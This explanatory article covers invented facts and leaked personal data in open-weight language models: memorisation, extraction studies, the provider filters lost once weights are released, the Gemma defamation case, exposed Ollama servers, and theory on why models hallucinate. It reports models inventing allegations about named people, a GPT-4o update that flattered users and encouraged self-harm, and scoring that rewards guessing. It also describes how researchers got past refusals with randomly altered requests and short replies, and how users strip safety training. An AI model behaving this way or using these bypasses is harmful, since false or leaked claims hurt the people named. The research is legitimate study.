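# Invented facts and leaked personal data in open-weight language models

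## What are open weights, memorisation and hallucination?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. The text these models generate can harm the people it names in two ways. It can include false claims about them, and it can repeat true information from the training text, such as a telephone number or home address. Hosted chatbots can cause the same harms, but the company that hosts a chatbot can filter its answers, keep logs and replace the model. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot do this with copies that other people run.

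### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word is usually a single token, while an unusual surname or an email address is split into several. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model uses to predict the next token from the ones before it. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that researchers have studied closely, has about 70 billion of them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

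At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). A decoding procedure, which is separate from the weights, then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt on the same hardware generally produces the same text. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, even though the weights are the same.

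The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If every token in a 50-token paragraph has probability 0.9, sampling produces the whole paragraph about once in 200 runs. At 0.99 per token, it does so in about 60% of runs. A five-token string at 0.9 per token is produced in full 59% of the time. Much personal data is short, so a model can produce it in full without being nearly certain of each token, as a long passage requires.

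The first and longest round of training produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Given a question, it may well add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make a chatbot, the developer trains the base model further on examples of requests and suitable replies, producing an instruction-tuned model. Developers often publish both versions, though the distinction is not always clear. Llama 3.1 70B has a separate "Instruct" version for chat, but Lemley and Cooper point out that even the plain version went through some later training and is not strictly a base model. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so what the base model learned from its original training text may remain.

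### What is open about an open-weight model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. This definition does not require developers to release the training text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, training data and training code of a national model together. When a developer withholds the training text, outsiders cannot search it for a particular person's details.

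The same weights can also reach people in two ways, through a company's service or as a release they can run themselves. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot put that model on its API, an interface through which other people's software sends prompts to the company's servers, and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For twelve days people could use Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service. Since then a university or a company has been able to run it on its own machines and choose its own decoding procedure, without anyone else monitoring its use.

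A hosted product also has parts around the model, such as checks on prompts and outputs. Lemley and Cooper note that these parts can stop a product from returning text that the model has memorised, and Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights. When a hosted chatbot refuses to give out someone's address, the refusal is evidence about the product, and the weights may still contain the address.

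### Personal data, memorisation, extraction and hallucination

Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It includes public information, such as a work address on a staff page. Information without a name can also count, since a job title and a small employer may be enough to identify someone. A false statement about a named person's health is personal data too, because it still relates to that person.

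A model has memorised a piece of training text when its weights encode that text, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare the effect to a die that lands on one face 95% of the time. The weights do not store text the way a file or database does. Even a model's developers generally cannot identify which numbers encode a given sentence, so researchers study memorisation mainly through what models output.

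Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text, exactly or almost exactly. Formal definitions differ on how close the match must be and how many attempts are allowed. A user may also receive memorised text without trying to, which Lemley and Cooper call regurgitation. They add that researchers have seldom studied how often this happens.

Lemley, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The match was 99.2% on simple measures of similarity, and most of the differences were in formatting or between American and British spelling. The researchers then tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. They used prompts of several lengths but never got a near-verbatim passage.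 Instead, the model produced fluent pages in a suitable hard-boiled style, with the names of characters whom the prompt had not mentioned. So the weights held something about the novel, but this procedure could not extract its wording. Another procedure might, so the failure does not prove that the text is absent from the weights.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that presents as fact something false or unsupported. The imitation Kadrey pages are harmless as pastiche, but they would have been a hallucination if someone had asked for the novel's actual first chapter and received them as the answer. The model generates text the same way in both cases, as it does for *Harry Potter*. It computes probabilities, the decoding procedure picks a token, and neither step checks whether the result is true. The model computes probabilities for every prompt, even one about a person whom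 the training text never mentioned.

### One email address, three possible origins

Ilse Varnholt is a fictional surveyor at a fictional engineering firm. The firm forms staff email addresses from the first initial and surname, so hers begins with "ivarnholt@". Somebody asks an open-weight model for her work email, and the model outputs an address at the firm's domain.

The model may have memorised the address. Suppose Ilse once spoke at a conference, dozens of websites copied the programme with her contact details, and the developer's training text included those copies. The weights now link her name to that exact string, so when the model outputs "ivarnholt", somebody has extracted her personal data.

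Now suppose that Ilse's address was in no training document, though the addresses of sixty colleagues were. The weights capture the firm's pattern, the prompt supplies her name, and the model again outputs "ivarnholt". No record of Ilse has leaked, but the person who asked still has a working address for her. It is safer to call this output a correct guess than a hallucination, because the second label depends on whether a firm's usual pattern counts as support for a claim about one employee.

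The model might instead output "evarnholt". That address belongs to Erik Varnholt in the accounts department, who will receive messages meant for Ilse, perhaps confidential ones. The model has fabricated a fact about Ilse, but it may also have leaked Erik's address. If his address appeared at the bottom of the firm's press releases, the model may have reproduced memorised training text and attached it to the wrong person.

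A reader cannot tell from the output which of these things happened. The string "ivarnholt" is the same whether the model memorised it or guessed it. An address with "evarnholt" is wrong but has the right form and domain, so only a reader who already knows Ilse's address can see the mistake. Even that reader cannot tell from the string whether the model had memorised Erik's address or merely got an initial wrong.

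Asking again is of limited help in telling a memorised address from an invented one. Greedy decoding will normally return the same address each time in either case. Under sampling, an address guessed from a strong pattern can recur almost as consistently as a memorised one. For example, the address might take five tokens, with made-up probabilities of 0.85 for the initial, 0.95 for the surname and 0.99 for each of three tokens in the domain, which the model has seen in the colleagues' addresses. The model would then produce the full address in 78% of runs without any memory of Ilse. Asking the model where it found the address does not settle the question either, since the same next-token process produces the reply, which may itself be invented.

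An investigator needs more than the output to tell whether the model memorised Ilse's address or guessed it. If the training text is available, the investigator can search it for the address, but developers seldom publish that text. Otherwise, the investigator can ask the model for the addresses of similar people whose addresses were certainly not in the training text, such as invented colleagues at the same firm. If the model fills in the pattern just as readily for them, its success with Ilse is weak evidence of memorisation. Lemley and Cooper warn that a badly designed extraction test can count chance output as memorised text, and that some published work has this flaw. The risk is serious for an address that follows a rule, but negligible for a whole novel, because a model would not produce 304 matching pages by chance.

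### How capable and how widely used open-weight models are

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily between releases (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out), and companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

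The gap varies by test, though. An autumn report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), put open models two to five months behind on a combined leaderboard. But on a test of scientific work, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public tests. Public test scores may therefore overstate how capable open models are.

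Use is harder to count, and most of the figures come from companies that route their customers' prompts to many different models. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models handled 56% of all tokens on the gateway of the web-hosting company Vercel in August 2026. At the data company Databricks, their share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026) in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. Databricks has more than 10,000 customer organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), but its comparison includes only the models it hosts itself. These figures also exclude the use of ChatGPT and other consumer apps. Mozilla published a broader survey of developers, in which 29% used only open models, 21% used only closed ones, and 50% used both.

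Gateways don't record the use of models that run on users' own machines, but download counts give a rough idea of it. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, although their tally by region comes to 2.04 billion. Both totals are poor guides to use, because automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves thousands of people from that copy counts once. About 75% of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on a good laptop.

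## Why can a provider's filters not be relied on once weights are public?

The filters and logging around a hosted chatbot are separate programs on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the model gets its weights and a few small files needed to run them. The filters and logging remain with the company, as do the staff who deal with complaints.

### What a download leaves out

| Protection | Where it works | Does it come with the weights? |
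| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and output classifiers | Server | No, unless the developer publishes them too |
| List of blocked names | Server | No |
| Filter against copied text | Server | No |
| Rate limit | Server | No |
| Logs | Server | No |
| Correction after a complaint | Server, or a new version of the weights | Only if the developer changes the weights, and only in later downloads |
| Withdrawal of the model | Server | No, existing copies keep working |
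| Refusal training | Weights | Yes, though users can weaken it |

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that sorts text into categories such as "asks for a private address". Developers can publish classifiers with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable. A published classifier saves work for a deployer who wants a filter, but the deployer still has to install it and leave it on.

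A list of blocked names is a cruder filter. If the fictional surveyor Ilse Varnholt complains that a chatbot invents a criminal record for her, the provider can add her name to the list, and the server will stop every answer that contains it. This can take minutes, and nobody has to find out why the model makes the claim. But the list also blocks true statements about Ilse and about anyone who shares her name, and it misses an answer that calls her "the senior surveyor" at her firm. The list doesn't change the model's weights, so a downloaded copy can still generate the claim.

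Filters against copied text compare an answer with an index of documents and block it when too many consecutive words match. They offer little protection for contact details, because a filter set to catch passages from books will ignore a five-token match such as an email address.

Rate limits cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time. They matter for text that a model produces only occasionally, like the earlier 50-token paragraph, which appears about once in 200 runs. If a provider limits a user to twenty attempts, the user has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Someone who runs the model a thousand times on a home computer has a more than 99% chance, though a person who doesn't already know the paragraph must still pick it out from the other outputs.

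Holding the weights also gives a user more control over each attempt to extract text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used commercial APIs, which provided no token probabilities and little control over decoding. The earlier extraction of a whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B relied on beam search, a decoding procedure that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. Those APIs did not offer beam search, but anyone can run it on downloaded weights.

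Logs let a provider notice misuse and close an account. They can also help someone harmed by an answer, since they may show what the model generated, when, and for how many users. But whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to keep any logs.

Casper and colleagues compare how OpenAI could correct two of its models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but each deployer has to choose to install it.

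Casper and colleagues accept that an open model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, but they know of no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies.

Unlike a filter, refusal training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy still declines the requests it was trained to decline. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove these refusals, sometimes unintentionally, and people have published thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Even intact refusals do little to prevent invented facts, because a model will normally answer an ordinary question, such as where somebody went to university, and the answer may be false.

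### What OpenAI said about gpt-oss

OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other developers would build the systems that run the models. It wrote that some of these developers would need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products and API.

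The refusals in the weights worked well in OpenAI's tests. On its standard set of forbidden requests, both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. They also did about as well as o4-mini against known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini when a user's prompt contradicted the deployer's instructions. Many deployers rely on such instructions, for example by placing "never give out home addresses" before every conversation. OpenAI conceded that they may prevent fewer jailbreaks in gpt-oss, and said that deployers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. A small deployer may not have the staff or hardware to do this.

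The models' written reasoning also needs a filter. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, so that others could monitor it for misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain hallucinated content, and OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. This is a concern for questions about people, on which both models hallucinated more than o4-mini. An application that displays the unfiltered reasoning could show a false claim that the final answer leaves out.

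Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also fine-tuned it as a well-equipped attacker might, to test biological, chemical and cyber risks. OpenAI concluded that the altered model still fell short of its threshold for high risk. The result does not show how much personal data a fine-tuned copy might reveal.

### The withdrawal of Gemma

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight models, some small enough to run on a phone. In late October 2025, Google also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website where developers can try models without installing anything. A US senator's complaint that autumn showed how far a developer can withdraw such a model.

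At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Marsha Blackburn (2025), a Republican from Tennessee, raised a false story that Gemma had generated about a conservative activist. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, answered that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. The next day Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a second example, this time about herself. When asked whether anyone had accused her of a serious crime, Gemma had generated an invented allegation set during an election campaign, with the wrong year. It had also generated links to supposed news articles, which led to error pages or unrelated stories.

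Blackburn gave Google until 6 November to explain how the model came to produce the allegation, and whether the cause was the training data, the fine-tuning or the way Google ran the model. She also asked which tests and filters should have caught it, and what Google would do to "remove the defamatory material from Gemma" and prevent similar output. Asking for removal assumes that the material is in the model. If the model assembled the story from general patterns, as it can with any prompt, there may be no stored passage to remove. Blackburn saw the output as part of a consistent bias against conservatives, but two examples cannot establish that, because they don't show how often the model invents similar stories about other politicians.

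Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on 31 October, within hours of the letter's publication. In a statement quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, Google described AI Studio as a tool for developers and referred to reports of other people using Gemma there to ask factual questions. It said it had removed the model "to prevent this confusion" and that the Gemma models were "not meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) also included a statement in which Google called hallucination a challenge, particularly for smaller open models like Gemma.

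*Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API and that anyone could still download it. Google could have closed the API and removed its own download pages, but it could not have removed the copies that people already had.

Blackburn (2025) made much the same point in a second letter on 19 November. By her account, Google had replied that all language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient response. She objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. Her test shows that a Google product could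 avoid this particular answer. But Gemini is a different model from Gemma, and Google can put filters around it, so the test does not establish whether the model or a filter made the difference. If it was a filter on the server, Google could not have built it into Gemma's weights.

Google claims some contractual power over downloaded copies. Its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, reserve a right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise". If Google ends the agreement because a user has broken it, the user must delete every copy. Google can enforce this duty only against people it can identify, and it cannot switch off a copy on a computer without an internet connection. It is also unclear whether someone breaks the terms by asking an ordinary question and getting a false answer.

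By April 2026, Gemma was back in AI Studio, where Google offered the two larger models from its *Gemma 4* announcement. Google released the new weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose copyright permission cannot be revoked. Google reported that developers had by then downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. If Google corrected one of its original models, the makers of those variants would have to apply the correction themselves.

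### Hosted filters also fail

Losing a provider's filters would matter little if they did little good, and they do fail. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied.

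The researchers needed a measure that would count near copies without counting chance matches. They looked for runs of identical words, joined runs separated by only a few words, and discarded any resulting passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Their score is the number of matching words in the remaining passages divided by the number of words in the book. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

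| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

This book was unusually easy to extract. Most of the experiments on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. GPT-4.1's score is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its weights may encode much more of the book than the researchers extracted.

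Filters that look for exact matches miss text with small changes. Suppose a filter blocks any answer that shares fifty consecutive words with *Pride and Prejudice*. A model could reproduce a whole chapter without triggering it by changing one word in every forty, and the text would still be recognisable. Similarly, a filter that looks for an unbroken row of digits misses a telephone number written with spaces. Providers can loosen the match to catch such changes, but the filter then also blocks more innocent text. Ahmed and colleagues did not test individual filters, but they found that keeping each reply short helped them avoid output filters.

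A determined user can sometimes get past a hosted filter. Its advantage over a filter supplied with open weights is that the user cannot switch it off and the provider can repair it. Repairs can be slow. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, although the researchers do not say that their findings were the reason. Meta has no comparable way to withdraw the copies of Llama 3.1 70B on other people's machines.

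These percentages also do not show how likely a model is to leak personal data. The measure ignores anything under 100 words, so it cannot detect a leaked address, and a model that has memorised a famous novel may not have memorised a particular person's details.

### Other hosts can add filters, but many servers have no login

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can add its own classifiers, name lists and logs. For its customers, an open-weight model may be as well protected as a closed one. But a correction by one host does not affect the others, so someone like Ilse would have to find every company that serves the model and persuade each of them. A user whom one host blocks can also move to another or run the model at home.

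Surveys of self-hosted servers give some idea of how carefully people run models themselves. Most of these surveys concern Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. One configuration change opens it to the internet, and its API has no built-in login, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out. Anyone who finds an open server can send prompts to its models, copy them or delete them. *Ollama in the Wild* adds that several large cloud companies offer ready-made or documented ways to install Ollama, which makes it easier for inexperienced people to run a server.

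The security firms SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Fewer were open at any one time, because 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. More than half of the hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home broadband. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common model families, so copies of an older Gemma generation were running outside Google's control. At least 201 hosts used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training.

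A later one-day scan found far fewer servers. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, with Germany ahead of China and the United States. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models showed signs of access by strangers, such as models loaded from an unfamiliar internet address. The true share may be higher, since a stranger who only sends prompts leaves no trace in that list. The two counts can't establish whether the number of open servers is falling, because the earlier scan ran for months. Censys found that the number of AI tools exposed to the internet grew by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*), but that figure includes software other than Ollama.

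These scans measure whether strangers can reach a model, not how often it invents or leaks facts about people, and they miss every private server that is set up properly. But they do show that thousands of operators have left out a login, which is a simpler precaution than an output filter. And if a company puts its filter in a chat website but leaves the Ollama server behind it exposed, a stranger can bypass the filter by sending prompts straight to the model.

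### Local models keep prompts private

People sometimes choose an open-weight model because it doesn't involve a provider. A doctor who uses a model on the clinic's own computer to summarise a patient's notes sends nothing to an outside company. With a hosted service, the patient's privacy depends on the provider's terms. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question* warns that Google may use prompts from the free tier of AI Studio to improve its products, and recommends the paid tier for sensitive material. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI suggests that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles.

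This is a strong argument for local models, and a filter on a distant server would undo part of the benefit because the server would have to receive the text to check it. But the privacy protects the doctor and the patients whose notes are in the prompt. It does not help Ilse if the model has memorised her address or generates a false story about her. The lack of a log protects the patients, but it also makes it harder for Ilse to find out what the model has written about her for other people.

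The benefit also depends on how the clinic sets up its computer. Some of the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found appeared to be connected to document collections that the model searches before it answers. If the clinic's model can search patient files and its server is open to the internet, a stranger may be able to get those files by asking the model for them.

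## Why do language models invent facts, and how often do open ones do it?

Language models invent facts partly because no training text contains every fact, and partly because the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave this explanation, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) refined it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They support the argument about missing facts with a mathematical proof about base models, but have weaker evidence for the argument about tests, which concerns incentives.

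### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

Imagine a program that has to sort statements into valid and false. Half of its test statements come from an error-free body of text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is-it-valid" problem. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

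err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test statements the rule sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in real text.

Training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave those statements too much probability overall, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, which is what training optimizes. A well-trained base model that cannot separate true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore generate false ones too. Some models never make an error, such as one that outputs only "I don't know", but they are useless for predicting text.

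Suppose the training text does not mention Ilse Varnholt's birthday. Excluding 29 February, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If we ignore "I don't know" for the moment, a base model that has learned only what birthdays look like gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as false. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate of 364/365 is also 99.7%.

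Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Models make far fewer mistakes in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns that appear repeatedly in the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how often new questions will concern birthdays missing from a model's training text by counting the birthdays that appear in it exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only one about that person. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. A new question drawn from the same source is much like the removed statement,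 so about 20% of new questions should concern a birthday missing from the training text.

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements and s is the share that appear only once. With s at 20%, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. Some calibrated model can provably keep it below 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to an achievable rate. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 90 percentage points, too large for the bound to be useful.

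The bound uses birthdays mentioned once in the training data to estimate how many others are missing from it altogether. The bound does not imply that a model gets the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since the model may have memorised some of them.

The 20% is also an average over questions that resemble the training text, where famous people appear often. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. A private person may appear in one obituary or one set of town meeting notes, or nowhere. If someone's birthday is not in the text, a model that names a date will almost always be wrong, so these errors are most common for obscure people. A model may guess Ilse's email address from her firm's pattern, but her birthday and home telephone number follow no pattern.

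Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know". The newer proof covers both and shows that cleaning the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not solve the problem. That makes sense because such examples record what the writer of a document did not know, which is different from what the model does not know.

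### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training base models further to admit ignorance has reduced hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing enough of it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at Ilse's birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

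A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess pays only when the chance of being right is above t = L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score from answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
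| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties of this kind are rare. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave a little. They also compared two hosted OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

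Another experiment on SimpleQA tested a safeguard on four leading closed models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for each error, however, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

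Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. When they did, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. It also helped slightly when there was no penalty, but for that test they had changed the method to pick the better of two answers and never abstain. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

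Training experiments on open models provide more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 factual questions using several reward schemes. Rewarding only right answers produced high accuracy, but the models stopped abstaining and hallucinated heavily. Several existing methods that reward abstention made the models abstain too often, which greatly reduced their accuracy. *KARL*'s own method, which adjusts the reward to the model's apparent knowledge, achieved the best balance between accuracy and avoiding hallucination.

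### Objections to this account

The count of once-mentioned facts does not explain every common hallucination. Models are known for inventing books and articles, yet most real publications appear many times, on authors' websites, in library catalogues and in other works' references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute these errors to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain errors in counting letters in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens and not letters, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the count right. These explanations are plausible, but they mean that a model's error rate can be high even when the share of once-mentioned facts is low.

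The bound also covers only calibrated base models, and most people use models with further training. A developer can avoid the bound by making the model worse at imitating text and better at abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to the common view. They give the example of a program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

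*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts the account by Kalai and colleagues with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as an error, whereas Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as valid. This difference matters for Ilse because a model that declines to give her birthday does her no harm.

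The argument about grading has a bigger gap. It assumes that developers choose data and training methods to raise their test scores, which is likely, but the experiment with the safeguard did not test this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *KARL* shows the effect of using right-or-wrong grading as the training reward, which is a stronger pressure than a public ranking.

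Human feedback may be another cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If someone asks when Ilse was convicted of fraud, and she never was, such training could push a model to accept the premise and supply a year. Better grading of factual quizzes would not necessarily fix this, because the error starts with the user's question.

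Even so, there is evidence that models can often predict when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work in which larger models estimated fairly accurately how likely they were to answer multiple-choice and true-or-false questions correctly. This supports the view that developers could train models to abstain more often, though questions about an obscure person's career are seldom multiple-choice.

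### PersonQA, a test of facts about people

OpenAI's PersonQA asks about publicly available facts about people. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported an accuracy, the share of questions that a model answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, the share it answered wrongly. The two do not add up to 100%, and the remainder is presumably questions that the model declined. The last two columns here follow from OpenAI's figures:

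| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 56% |

OpenAI's older hosted model o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%. The gpt-oss card does not include o1, so comparing gpt-oss with o1 is less direct than comparing it with o4-mini.

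OpenAI said the results were expected because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. The scores fit this explanation, as gpt-oss-20b got about half as many questions right as gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model is also easier to run at home, because it needs only 16 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b needs a data-centre chip with 80 GB.

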